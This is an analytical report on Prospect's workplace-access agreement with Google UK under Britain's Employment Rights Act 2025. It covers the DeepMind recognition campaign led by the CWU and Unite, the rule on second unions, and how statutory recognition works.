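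Google has also agreed to set up a European Works Council, a body of elected staff representatives from several countries. EU law requires large companies that operate in at least two member states to create one if employees ask. The company must inform and consult the council on decisions that could affect jobs or working conditions across Europe, but it can still go ahead if the representatives object.

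Google did not have to include its British staff, because the UK has left the EU. According to UNI Europa, the employees who negotiated the agreement got the UK and Switzerland included as an exception. Unite's specialist on works councils supported them through more than three years of talks. A union therefore helped create part of the staff's internal representation, so "direct dialogue" and unions are less separate than Google's statement suggests.

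An employer can have respectable reasons to prefer its own groups. All staff can usually vote for the representatives, whereas a union answers to its members, who may be a minority. DeepMind's management said in November that it had listened to staff who opposed a union as well as those who wanted one, Bot Mutiny reported. Employees may also understand the company's products better than an outside official, and managers may be more willing to show them confidential plans. Prospect's officials now have access to Meta's staff as well as Google's, so some caution about secrets would be understandable.

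The manufacturers' organisation Make UK argues that businesses that engage openly with staff are often better placed to deal with concerns before they escalate. But its *Trade union reforms* also warns that good relations are no substitute for complying with the law.

Google also has more self-interested reasons to prefer an internal group to a union. An internal group rarely has its own lawyers or money, and it cannot organise a lawful strike. Its members also depend on the company for their jobs, which seriously weakens their position when redundancies are discussed. The TUC's Paul Nowak argues that employers do not have to choose between dealing with a union and talking to their staff, because communication between staff and management is better where there is a union.

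Google's American staff tried direct dialogue in July 2026, when more than 4,500 of them signed a petition for protection against layoffs. According to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026), organisers who took it to the chief executive's office met mostly closed doors, although an employee there agreed to pass it on. The Alphabet Workers Union, which delivered the petition, said Google had offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 workers since the campaign began. If the campaign caused those offers, staff can win something from Google without union recognition. But a union ran the campaign, so it is weak evidence that staff can do without one.

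### The 2023 job cuts

Google's dealings with Unite in 2023 are the best-documented example of how it treated a union in Britain before the law changed. In January 2023 Google announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs worldwide. Unite, which already had members at Google, tried to represent them in the redundancy process. By April the dispute had led to a lunchtime protest outside the King's Cross headquarters.

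Davenport, in *Google staff protest at Kings Cross HQ over redundancy dispute*, reported that hundreds of employees took part. IT Pro's *Google staff stage London office walkouts in layoffs protest* described Unite's footage as showing dozens. Both could be right, because a video rarely shows a whole crowd. Even several hundred people would have been a small share of Google's UK workforce.

Unite made three main complaints:

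- Managers ignored most of the concerns that its elected workplace representatives raised.
- Google held one-to-one redundancy consultations and would not let union representatives attend.
- Google refused to hear individual grievances about the process, because a formal grievance would have given the employee a right to bring a union representative.

On the third complaint, British law allows workers to take a union official or a colleague to a formal grievance hearing, but gives them no general right to take one to a redundancy consultation. Google could therefore lawfully keep Unite out of the consultations. Refusing to hear grievances to keep workers from being accompanied would be harder to defend, but the only evidence that Google did so is Unite's account.

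Matt Whaley, a regional officer at Unite, accused the company of "union busting". Whaley said he had written twice to Matt Brittin, then Google's president in Europe, and that Brittin replied both times that "we don't recognise unions and we're not talking to you". Whaley was summarising the replies at a protest, and Brittin's actual wording may have been more polite.

Google's spokesperson did not answer these accusations one by one. The company said it was following all UK legal requirements and had been "constructively engaging and listening to our employees through numerous meetings." This is consistent with Unite's account, since Google could have held many meetings with employees while refusing to meet their union.

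Whaley also told Davenport that he had been inside the King's Cross building several times to help members with individual problems. He said this changed suddenly once Unite's membership grew, and that "they don't want us in the building". If this is accurate, Google was willing to admit a union official for individual cases but could stop whenever it liked. A union with a statutory access agreement could now complain to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) if that happened.

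It is unclear how many people at Google belonged to Unite at the time. Davenport reported that more than 1,000 had joined in the few months since the job cuts were announced, while IT Pro wrote that Unite represented "hundreds" of UK staff. The larger figure may include people in Ireland, where Unite also has members.

The 2023 dispute supports the view that Google changed course in 2026 because of the law, since Google mostly declined to work with a union when it had no legal duty to do so. The comparison is imperfect, because Google was dealing with a different union during mass redundancies, when the two sides had more to fight about. But Google was still reluctant in May 2026, when it rejected a request to recognise two unions at DeepMind, though it offered talks through a conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation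 body* (2026).

Google formed a partnership with Community, another British union, to train Community's members in using AI. This suggests that Google objects to bargaining with its own employees' representatives, not to unions in general.

### How far the law explains the agreement

Prospect announced the agreement on the first working day after the right of access took effect. Even if the union had made a formal request on 30 October, the statutory timetable would have let Google negotiate until late December, so no deadline forced it to sign when it did.

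The two sides probably began talking before the right took effect, although neither has said when. Chambers' *What can you do if you receive a trade union access request* noted in the spring that some unions were already approaching employers in anticipation of the law.

An early agreement can still result from the law if both sides know what would happen without one. Google would probably have lost if it had refused and Prospect had gone to the CAC. Lawyers who advise employers largely agree, though they have reason to look for a way out. Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026) called the test for refusing access altogether "a very challenging threshold". Walker Morris's *The new trade union right to access workplaces* told clients to expect the CAC to grant requests in some form. *Knock, Knock*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market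 think tank critical of the law, also found a "strong presumption in favour of maximal access".

Google also could not have relied on its internal groups, since Chambers advised that good staff relations are not in themselves a basis for refusing a request. Google would have had a weak case, though these are still predictions because no dispute under the new right could reach the CAC before late November.

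Google is much less likely to have signed for fear of a fine, and refusing would not have brought one anyway. TechSpot reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $109.9 billion in a single quarter. At about $1.30 to the pound, Alphabet takes in £500,000, the maximum fine, in under a minute. Its operating profit for the quarter was $39.7 billion, so it makes that amount in profit in a little over two minutes.

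If Google had resisted, it would also have needed lawyers and managers to fight a case that would probably have delayed Prospect by only a few months. It might have had to explain in public why it was keeping out a union that Meta had just let in. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises employers to train managers on access agreements partly to avoid "allegations of anti-union behaviour" and protect their reputations. Google had already faced such allegations in 2023, and a refusal would have revived them.

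Signing early may also have given Google more control over the terms. Lewis Silkin tells employers that a blanket refusal is unlikely to work, but that negotiating lets them "shape and limit the practical impact". Conventus Law, a legal news service, suggested that employers who prepared early might manage requests on their own terms. *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (Rowlands, Bracebridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employer can ask for fewer visits than the weekly access in the model terms.

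Prospect may have made a concession to Google by accepting fewer visits than it could have obtained from the Central Arbitration Committee, but the terms of the agreement are undisclosed.

The negotiations are weak evidence that Google acted freely, because the law was meant to work through negotiation. According to Freshfields' *Beyond the Employment Rights Act* (2026), the government prefers employers and unions to agree access voluntarily, outside the statutory process. The law firm Mills & Reeve found "considerable incentives" throughout the procedure for them to do so. If the law works as intended, most agreements will look voluntary, including many that employers would not have signed without it.

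Compliance is the only one of these motives that Google has stated. The others are inferences from its circumstances and from legal advice that is not specific to Google and that it may not have followed. Google's explanation also deserves some caution, because staff in the United States were campaigning for job protections. That gave the company a reason to present the agreement as a British legal requirement rather than a concession that employees elsewhere could ask for.

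The law is the most convincing explanation for why Google let a union recruit in its offices at all. Google had previously shown little interest in working with unions representing its staff, and it could expect to lose if it refused. The law is a weaker explanation for why Google signed so quickly. Google may plausibly have wanted to protect its reputation or control the terms, but there is no direct evidence of either.

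### Whether unions can use the right widely

If Google signed mainly because of the law, other employers should come under the same pressure, but only if unions ask them for access. Lewis Silkin doubts that unions can ask very many, because decades of decline have left them with relatively few organisers. The firm expects them to concentrate on workplaces where they are already active, along with some high-profile companies. CMS's *Employment Rights Bill deep dive 3* likewise predicted that unions would focus on places where recruitment was most likely to succeed, such as larger employers.

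Google is large and famous, and unions had already recruited there, so it could hardly have hoped to avoid a request. A little-known company with 200 staff might reasonably hope to. The law may therefore have put more pressure on Google than it will on most employers.

Prospect should be able to manage visits to Google and Meta. Weekly sessions at both companies would mean about 100 a year. If each took a union official half a day, including travel, the total would be around 50 working days, or less than a quarter of one person's working year. Weekly sessions at 100 companies would need 11 or 12 people working on nothing else. That is roughly a fifth of Prospect's full-time negotiators, though other staff and volunteers could share the work.

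Lewis Silkin also doubts whether unions can offer enough to persuade the people they reach to join. This may be the harder problem at Google, where many staff are well paid and could find another job. The surge in membership that Unite reported in 2023 came after Google announced job cuts, even though the union had no right to hold recruitment sessions in the building. Prospect's success may depend more on how secure Google's staff feel than on how often the union's officials visit.

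## Why DeepMind is left out, and whether the deal limits other unions

Prospect's agreement excludes Google DeepMind, and neither Google nor Prospect appears to have given a public reason. The CWU and Unite have sought recognition there since May 2026. DeepMind staff have objected mainly to military use of their work rather than to job cuts.

DeepMind's exclusion matters because the new right of access favours whichever union gets in first. This helps the CWU and Unite at DeepMind but may count against them in the rest of Google's UK business.

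### The recognition campaign at DeepMind

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as developing weapons, according to a WIRED report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). Google published the pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that the company then abandoned. Staff had therefore once changed Google's policy without a union. But Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that current and former employees think layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened their position. One DeepMind researcher saw a union as a way of "restoring that leverage".

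In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini AI models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter opposing the deal. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts, so a researcher who objected could not easily avoid such deals by moving to a competitor.

DeepMind employees who belonged to the CWU then voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98% were in favour. Stan dates the vote to April, while a CWU statement of 20 May places it "earlier this month". Nolan reported the result on 5 May, so voting had finished by then. The reports do not say how many people took part. The result could be 49 votes out of 50 or 490 out of 500, so the percentage alone does not show how widely the laboratory's staff supported recognition.

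The CWU's members voted only on whether their union should make a request, though several headlines announced that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was legally correct because nobody had asked DeepMind's staff as a whole.

The two unions made that request in a letter to management in early May and gave Google 10 working days to respond. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote that he hoped "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary", according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

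Google turned down voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered to meet the unions through Acas, the publicly funded service that helps employers and unions reach agreement. The CWU welcomed the offer and called the coming talks a "historic first". Google's spokesperson called it "a standard next step". Reuters pointed out that the offer also delayed any statutory process by opening a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend.

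Without an extension, that period would have ended around mid-June, but the unions did not apply to the CAC until 12 November. They may have agreed to keep talking or wanted more time to recruit, but the reports do not explain the gap.

The two sides disagree about how management handled the talks. Chadfield told WIRED that staff had been "ignored" and that management had left the matter to its human resources and labour relations people, who treated it as a "box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset".

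Companies normally send such people to meet a union, so that part of Chadfield's complaint is weak on its own. But these representatives could hardly have promised to end a Pentagon contract. If nobody with authority over the contracts attended, staff had some reason to feel the talks could not address their main concern.

In their November application, the unions asked the CAC to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. On the same day, the employees leading the campaign emailed all UK staff, urging them to vote in the expected ballot. They said they wanted collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". The email shows that organisers inside a company can reach their colleagues without an access agreement, although they may take a greater personal risk than a union official would.

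### What the staff want and how Google has replied

In May the campaign had four main demands, which Computer Weekly lists:

- Google should stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI.
- It should restore its commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools.
- It should create an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Individual employees should have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

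The first of these demands would require Google to give up government customers, whereas a right of refusal would let it keep the contracts as long as enough other people were willing to do the work. A right of refusal might therefore be the easiest for Google to accept, but it would also do the least for employees who want the military work to stop altogether.

The employees who spoke to Steinhorn for an article published on 1 December emphasised the right to refuse work, particularly on technology that would let militaries automate killing or governments conduct surveillance. Only a few weeks earlier, WIRED reported that staff still intended to press Google to withdraw from its agreements with the US and Israeli militaries, so this emphasis does not mean that the campaign has dropped its other demands.

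Google has defended the contracts. In April its spokesperson Jenn Crider told The New York Times that the company was "proud" to provide AI services in support of national security. Crider also said that Google remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for "domestic mass surveillance", or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

That commitment is narrower than the one staff want back. The old pledge covered surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, wherever it took place, while Crider mentioned only domestic surveillance. Crider's wording also leaves room for autonomous weapons with some human oversight. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who joined the union campaign, resigned over what she saw as a lack of required oversight in the company's military contracts.

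A DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that leaders had repeatedly told staff Israel used their work only for administrative purposes. The employee accused Israel of genocide in Gaza and said even administrative help made it "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Any staff who share this view would object to the customer as well as the use, so closer oversight of weapons would not satisfy them.

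Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to change that clause, including in existing contracts. If it does, staff will have gained a concession through publicity before any union was recognised. The change would also help a union, since staff who fear breaking the clause may be reluctant to campaign openly.

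Some employees have considered putting more direct pressure on Google through "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve important products such as Gemini. These would probably count as industrial action, which a union cannot use the right of access to organise. Google also disputes whether recognition would allow staff to bargain over military contracts. When it rejected the unions' request in May, it described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday".

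### The position in December

DeepMind's staff have no ballot date yet, and there is no sign that the CAC has ordered a ballot. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that employees were voting "soon" but mentioned no CAC decision, so this seems to reflect what the campaigners expect.

According to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC)'s *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), a ballot can come only after two earlier steps. The CAC first decides whether an application can proceed. The employer and the unions then try to agree on the bargaining unit, and the CAC decides if they cannot. The CWU predicted in May that a formal ballot would follow "in the coming months", and campaigners were saying much the same in November, so claims that a ballot will happen soon warrant some caution.

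The CWU's application at Apple's shop in Cambridge gives a rough idea of the timing. The union applied on 15 May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) issued its decision on acceptance 22 days later, on 6 June. At that pace, the decision on DeepMind would come around 4 December 2026. The rest of the Apple case took almost another year, ending on 1 June 2026, when the CAC declared that the CWU was not entitled to recognition (Central Arbitration Committee, *Recognition Decision*, 2026).

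A similar delay would take the DeepMind case to late November 2027. It could move faster, because the government has simplified the recognition process since the Apple case began. But DeepMind is a much larger and more complicated workplace than a single shop, so the two sides have more to argue about.

The two published figures for the size of the bargaining unit are Bot Mutiny's 1,000 and Steinhorn's 1,200. Bot Mutiny's is probably closer to what the unions have proposed, because it comes from WIRED, whose reporter saw the application. Steinhorn also gives 1,200 as the size of the whole London office, and may have assumed that everyone there would be in the unit.

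Both figures could be right if about 200 people in the office are outside the proposed unit. Nolan's "around 1,000" and the CWU's "over 1,000" do not show whether this is the case, because both refer to staff at the London office in general terms. The number in the unit could still change if Google objects to the unions' proposal.

### Possible reasons for the exclusion

The recognition campaign is the most plausible reason for leaving DeepMind out, though no published account confirms it. Google had been in dispute with the CWU and Unite over DeepMind for almost six months when it signed with Prospect. Letting a third union recruit there would have made that dispute harder to settle and exposed Google to accusations of trying to split the vote.

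Prospect had its own reasons to stay out of DeepMind. All three unions belong to the Trades Union Congress, which has procedures for settling disputes between its members over who organises where. Prospect would also have had trouble winning over people who had spent months campaigning with other unions. Recruiting there could have gained it a few hundred members at most, and would have started a quarrel with the other two unions.

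DeepMind has its own registered company, so the exclusion may instead reflect how Google is organised, if "Google UK" in the statement Kelly quoted meant only the company registered under that name. But Google has not used the name consistently, so its wording does not show that this is the reason. In a statement to Nolan in May, Google said that "Google UK" had received the unions' letter about DeepMind's staff, but then said there was no recognised union at "Google DeepMind or Google UK", as if the two were separate.

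The law did not require Google to leave DeepMind out. The rule on second unions limits the access that the CAC is likely to order, but an employer can still admit as many unions as it likes. If DeepMind was left out because of the recognition campaign, that was a choice made by Google, Prospect or both.

Unions can still seek access to DeepMind's staff under separate rules for recognition cases. Since 30 October, this access has started when the CAC receives the application, according to Lewis Silkin. The CWU and Unite should therefore have been able to seek it from about 12 November. If an employer and a union cannot agree terms, the CAC has 10 working days to set them, as Hill Dickinson's *Trade unions* explains. The CAC has no such deadline under the general right of access, so the recognition route may well be quicker.

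DeepMind employees can still join Prospect as individuals, but the new agreement does not give them the chance to hear from it at work. This will matter most to those who want a union but do not support the campaign against military contracts, because the CWU and Unite are the only unions actively seeking to represent DeepMind staff.

### The rule on second unions

The CAC can depart from its usual presumption in favour of access if another independent union is in one of three positions in relation to the same workers:

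- The employer already recognises it.
- It has a statutory access agreement with the employer.
- It has a "live" request for recognition.

Under the regulations, it is reasonable for the CAC to refuse the second union in these circumstances, but it does not have to. Lewis Silkin interprets this to mean that, if the employer objects, the second union will have to show why it should still have access. The first union can support the employer's objection, which would probably make the objection more persuasive.

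The government justified the rule by saying that a second union could destabilise a workplace with established industrial relations. That concern is reasonable where a union has negotiated pay for years, because a newcomer could recruit by attacking every compromise the first union had made. It is much less convincing where the first union has only an access agreement. Prospect has not negotiated pay or conditions at Google, so there are few established relations for another union to disrupt yet.

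The rule applies differently to each group of Google's staff:

| Union seeking access | Workers it wants to reach | Possible obstacle under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect | DeepMind staff in the proposed bargaining unit | The CWU and Unite's request for recognition |
| Prospect | Any DeepMind staff outside that unit | None apparent |
| CWU and Unite | DeepMind staff | None from Prospect's agreement, which does not cover them |
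| CWU and Unite | Google's other UK staff | Prospect's agreement, if it is statutory |

#### Prospect at DeepMind

Prospect would probably struggle to get access to most of DeepMind's staff without Google's consent. The CWU and Unite have had an application before the CAC since 12 November, and it is almost certainly live. This was less clear when Prospect announced its agreement ten days earlier. Google had rejected the two unions' request in May and they had not yet applied to the CAC, so it was arguable whether the request was still live.

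Whether Prospect can gain access to DeepMind depends largely on the CWU and Unite's application to the CAC, in which Prospect has no part. If the CAC rejects the application, or the two unions lose a ballot, Prospect could ask for access without a competing request in its way. If the CWU and Unite win recognition, the CAC would have a stronger reason to keep Prospect out than it has while the application is pending.

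The roughly 200 people who may be outside the bargaining unit are a possible exception. The rule protects a union only when the same workers are involved, and the CWU and Unite have not asked to represent this group. Prospect could request access to them alone, though it would be awkward to invite only some of the people in an office to a meeting.

#### The CWU and Unite in the rest of Google

The rule could do more harm to the CWU and Unite outside DeepMind. According to Unite, the two unions launched a joint campaign for recognition across Google's UK workforce in August 2024, more than two years before Prospect signed its agreement. Prospect is now the union allowed to hold meetings in the offices.

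The campaign depends on reaching staff who belong to neither union. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* is aimed mainly at them, though anyone Google employs in the UK can sign. It says the unions need to show the CAC that a majority of workers support recognition, and promises that Google will not see who signed. A message to all staff through Google's own systems would greatly help such a petition. Prospect may now be able to send one, while the CWU and Unite still have to rely on members and public appeals.

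Prospect's agreement would count against other unions only if it is statutory, and neither side has disclosed whether it is. A private agreement does not trigger the rule, however much access it gives. Google would also have to object to another union's request. It might not, since hosting that union's meetings could be less trouble than a public argument over why it had admitted only Prospect.

If Google did object, the CWU and Unite would have a respectable case. They could point out that their campaign is older than Prospect's agreement and that Unite already had members at Google in 2023, and argue that there are no established industrial relations to protect. No published CAC decision yet shows how much weight such arguments carry, so the result is hard to predict.

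The unions had also applied to the Central Arbitration Committee in an earlier case, concerning Google UK Limited. The committee's page for that case, published on 21 November 2025, lists the application's progress but no decision. The application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when Google said it recognised no union in the UK. It is unclear whether the unions withdrew the application, lost the case or are still waiting for a decision.

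If that application was still pending on 2 November, the rule could have counted against Prospect. It made no difference because Google agreed to let Prospect in, so Prospect did not need the CAC. The rule appears to leave a loophole that lets an employer overlook one union's pending request when it wants to admit another, and later cite its agreement with the second union as a reason to keep out the first. There is no evidence that Google has done this.

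The CWU and Unite would have two options after a refusal. One is to wait, because a statutory access agreement lasts two years at most, as Rowlands and colleagues explain. If Prospect's agreement is statutory and took effect when it was announced, it will end by early November 2028 unless the parties replace it. But staff who are ready to join after a round of job cuts may have left or lost interest by then.

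The other way is to make a new application for recognition, which gives the union a separate right of access as soon as the CAC receives it. A union needs some support among the workers before it applies, so this would do little for one starting from nothing. It is more realistic for the CWU and Unite, which have been collecting signatures since 2024. An access agreement with Prospect would not prevent them from applying, because it does not make Prospect the staff's negotiator.

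### Choosing a moderate union

Employers could use the rule to sign with a union they find acceptable before a more difficult one arrives. Lewis Silkin advises employers worried about a particular union to consider recognising "another, more moderate union", or making a statutory access agreement with one. The firm says this would not block a militant union completely but is "likely to significantly reduce that risk".

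This advice appears to be lawful, but it fits poorly with the purpose of the right of access, which was to let workers hear from unions that their employer would rather keep out. An employer that follows the advice has a large say in which union its workers hear from. The requirement that a union be independent only partly prevents this, because it excludes unions that an employer controls but not those it prefers.

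The strategy also has drawbacks for the employer. A private arrangement would not provide the protection, so the company must accept a statutory agreement that the CAC can enforce with fines. It must also give a genuine union regular contact with its staff. The chosen union may recruit well and ask for recognition, which could make collective bargaining more likely for an employer whose main aim is to avoid it. The union may also turn out to be less moderate than the employer had hoped, particularly if employees with strong views join it because it is the only union they have met.

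No source shows that Google chose Prospect to keep other unions out. The timing would fit that motive, since Google refused to recognise the CWU and Unite at DeepMind in May and signed with Prospect in November. But the agreement excludes DeepMind, where the conflict was sharpest, so it doesn't help Google keep other unions out there. Meta also signed with Prospect, and reports of that agreement mention no competing campaign. Google may have chosen Prospect simply because it was the union asking for an agreement.

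Prospect is also not obviously the moderate choice in the rest of Google. In their petition, the CWU and Unite ask to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and the introduction of AI, which is arguably more ambitious. It is willing to strike too, as its civil service members did over pay in 2023. The contrast is clearer at DeepMind, where the other two unions have backed demands to end military contracts, but Prospect has no agreement there.

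The strategy would be more effective if Google went on to recognise Prospect. Lewis Silkin notes that employers have recognised moderate unions to block others from applying for statutory recognition. If Google did this, the CWU and Unite could lose both access and their best way around the access rule. Staff who preferred those unions would have good reason to complain that Google had chosen for them, especially if Prospect had few members when it gained recognition.

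Neither the CWU nor Unite appears to have commented publicly on Prospect's agreement, or to have said whether it has asked for similar access outside DeepMind. They may still be unhappy with the agreement, because unions often avoid criticising one another in public. Google's intentions would be clearer if they formally requested access. Google could offer them the same access as Prospect, or it could object, in which case it would have to explain to the CAC why access for one union was enough.

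## Whether access leads to recognition

In law, the access agreement brings Prospect no closer to recognition. Google could recognise the union voluntarily at any time, however few members it had. If Google refused, as it did at DeepMind in May, Prospect would have to use the statutory procedure, in which the CAC considers how many staff belong to the union and often how many vote for recognition. Access can help only by raising those numbers.

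### The statutory procedure

A union first writes to the employer to ask for recognition, naming the group of workers it wants to bargain for. The employer has 10 working days to reply, and an offer to negotiate adds at least 20 more, as it did at DeepMind. The procedure does not cover workplaces with fewer than 21 workers (Chapman, 2026, *Employment Rights Act*).

If the employer refuses, does not reply or cannot reach an agreement, the union can apply to the CAC. The union must attach its request letter and any reply from the employer. The CAC rejects applications without these documents, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

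The CAC then decides whether the application can proceed. The main hurdle is that at least 10% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit must belong to the union. The CAC gave 10% as the current figure in June 2026, though the Employment Rights Act 2025 allows ministers to lower it to as little as 2%. To check the figure, a CAC official can compare the employer's staff list with the union's membership list, without showing either side the other's list. Google would therefore learn what share of its staff had joined Prospect, but not who they were.

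Until 6 April 2026, the union also had to show that a majority of the workers were likely to support recognition. Unions usually did this with a petition. The government has abolished the test, so the CWU and Unite no longer need a majority of signatures on their Google petition to apply. The petition could still help them find supporters.

Once the CAC has accepted an application, the union and the employer try to agree on the bargaining unit, and they usually do. In the year to March 2026 the CAC decided 13 disputed units, up from eight the year before, and found the union's proposal appropriate in nine. It considers whether a unit is compatible with effective management and whether it would split the workforce into small groups. It also considers the workers' characteristics and location, and must take into account any other unit the employer considers appropriate, according to the Central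 Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* in a 2026 case. If the unit changes at this stage, the CAC checks that the application is still valid.

A union that has recruited a majority of the unit can ask the CAC to recognise it without a ballot. The CAC will normally agree unless it has a particular reason to hold a ballot, such as evidence that many members do not want the union to bargain for them. In the year to March 2026, unions won recognition without a ballot in 16 cases, and 11 cases went to a ballot.

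To win a ballot, the union now needs only a majority of the votes cast. Before April, at least 40% of everyone in the unit also had to vote for recognition.

After recognition, the union and the employer still have to agree on how to bargain. If they cannot, the CAC can impose a method, but it did not have to in any case that year.

#### How long it takes

A dispute over the bargaining unit can take up most of the time between a union's application and its recognition. The National Union of Journalists applied for recognition at the news company Politico on 17 November 2025. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2026) records that the CAC took more than five months to settle the unit. The CAC recognised the union without a ballot two weeks later. At Sapphire Technologies in Glasgow, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2025) came 88 days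 after the CWU applied, and recognition without a ballot followed 17 days later.

Cases move much faster when the two sides agree. In one 2026 case, the Central Arbitration Committee accepted the application on 11 June, the parties agreed on the bargaining unit by 22 June, and the committee gave notice of a ballot a week later.

Prospect has used this procedure at technology companies. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* on Prime Focus Technologies, Prospect applied for recognition there, the two sides disagreed about the bargaining unit, and the committee held a hearing in January 2026. Prospect has also made an application concerning Nokia. Google therefore has little reason to assume that Prospect would give up if refused voluntary recognition.

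#### What an employer can do

An employer could once block a union's application for recognition by quickly recognising a staff association that was not an independent union. *Trade union requirements*, the government's guidance for employers, lists the end of this tactic among the April changes. Google could not now block an application from Prospect this way, as long as Prospect applied to the CAC in time.

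The employer can campaign against the union during the recognition process, but a code of practice bans unfair methods. According to Chapman, routine management such as performance reviews will not generally break the code unless the employer intended to disrupt the process. This would matter at Google, which has reorganised repeatedly. A reorganisation would probably be acceptable if it was planned long before a recognition request, but not if it was aimed at a team full of union members.

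### What Prospect would need at Google

Suppose Prospect applied to represent a bargaining unit of 6,000 people, the top of the estimated range for the number of staff the access agreement covers. Prospect has not proposed a unit and might choose a much smaller one.

With a 10% membership threshold, Prospect would need 600 members before the CAC could accept its application. If the case then went to a ballot and half the unit voted, Prospect would need 1,501 of the 3,000 votes to win. Even if all 600 members voted for recognition, it would still need votes from 901 non-members.

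If 2,000 of the 3,000 voters supported Prospect, it would win by two to one under the present rules. Before April 2026 it would have lost, because it would have needed the support of 40% of the unit, or 2,400 people. The table compares the old and new rules at different turnouts.

| Turnout | Votes cast | Votes needed now | Votes needed before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,800 | 901 | 2,400 (impossible) |
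| 50% | 3,000 | 1,501 | 2,400 |
| 70% | 4,200 | 2,101 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 4,800 | 2,401 | 2,401 |
| 90% | 5,400 | 2,701 | 2,701 |

The old threshold made no difference once turnout reached 80%, because any majority then met it. At a turnout of 50% the union needed four-fifths of the votes, and below 40% it could not win at all. The change will therefore help unions most in workplaces where many people have no strong view and do not vote.

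The change also means Google would need staff who opposed the union to vote against it. Under the old rules, they could help to defeat it by staying at home.

### The Financial Conduct Authority case

Unite's attempt to win recognition at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, is a useful comparison for Google. The FCA had about 4,000 staff, including lawyers, accountants and technologists, and many of them worked from home. It preferred to deal with an internal staff committee. Unite applied to represent everyone below head of department, and the Central Arbitration Committee rejected the application in May 2022.

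The proposed unit had 3,980 workers, of whom 604, or 15%, belonged to Unite, which was above the 10% threshold. A petition for recognition had 1,242 signatures from the unit, 791 of them from non-members. The CAC assumed that all of Unite's members supported recognition and added the non-members who had signed, for a total of 1,395, or 35% of the unit. It decided that this was not enough to show that a majority was likely to be in favour.

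Unite would pass this stage today with about 200 more members than it needs. If those 1,395 people had all voted for recognition and every other voter had opposed it, Unite would also have won a ballot at any turnout up to about 70%. Under the old threshold, it would have needed at least 1,592 votes, whatever the turnout.

This calculation favours Unite, because signing a petition is easier than voting and the FCA disputed the signatures. Unite had already removed duplicate and fake names, such as Mickey Mouse, which helped to reduce the total from about 2,400 to 1,473 before the CAC did its own check. Some people who signed during a dispute with their employer might also have changed their minds. Still, the April changes would have turned a clear failure into a serious chance of winning.

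Unite blamed its result partly on a lack of access. It said the FCA had barred it from promoting membership on internal systems or organising on the premises, and had told building staff to remove leaflets that a member left around the office. It argued that it would reach the threshold if it could communicate with staff before a vote. The FCA replied that it did not let any outside organisation use its systems, and that most staff must have known about the campaign from the press and leafleting outside. The FCA estimated that only about 30 people had attended an online meeting Unite held for all employees in February 2022.

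Both arguments have some merit. Staff can know that a union exists without having had a chance to question it. But the low attendance suggests that many staff were not interested enough to join a video call, and access would not have changed that.

FCA staff are still seeking recognition. Law360's *FCA Employee Unions Win OK To Pursue Recognition* reports that two unions can now proceed with a joint application covering almost all employees.

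### Whether access raises membership

Unite said its membership at the FCA grew from about 100 in mid-2021 to more than 600 in April 2022, during a dispute over pay. The union had no general right to enter the offices. As at Google in 2023, people seem to have joined because they were worried, and to have found the union without much help from their employer.

These examples show that access is not essential, but it may still make a difference. Unite already had some members at the FCA who could talk to colleagues, yet 85% of the bargaining unit had not joined when the CAC checked. Access is probably most useful for reaching people who have a reason to join but know nobody in the union.

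It is hard to say how large this effect would be, but Australia's experience is a good reason to doubt that access alone will bring rapid growth in union membership in Britain. Australia has long allowed union officials with a permit to enter workplaces and talk to workers who are eligible to join, usually after giving 24 hours' notice. Union membership there still fell from about 40% of employees in the early 1990s to about 13% in 2024. The end of compulsory membership in many workplaces and the loss of manufacturing jobs contributed to the decline, which might have been steeper without the right of entry.

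A convincing test would compare union membership over several years at similar workplaces where unions did and did not gain access, but the British right of access is too new for that.

The target at Google is demanding by British standards. Prospect would need 10% of the assumed unit to join it. In the early 2020s, only about 12% of private-sector employees in the UK belonged to a union of any kind, and the share was lower in information and communication, Google's industry.

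If Prospect started with no members and wanted 600 within two years, it would have to recruit about six people a week, plus replacements for members who left the company. Six a week sounds achievable for a union that can hold weekly sessions and message all staff, but the first few months will probably be the easiest, because the keenest people tend to join first.

### Amazon's Coventry warehouse

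Even a union with strong support can lose a recognition ballot. In July 2024, workers at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry voted on whether the GMB should bargain for them. The union lost by fewer than 30 votes, with 49.5% of voters in favour.

The vote took place under the old rules, which included the 40% threshold. The GMB would also have lost under the present rules, because it did not win a majority of the votes cast.

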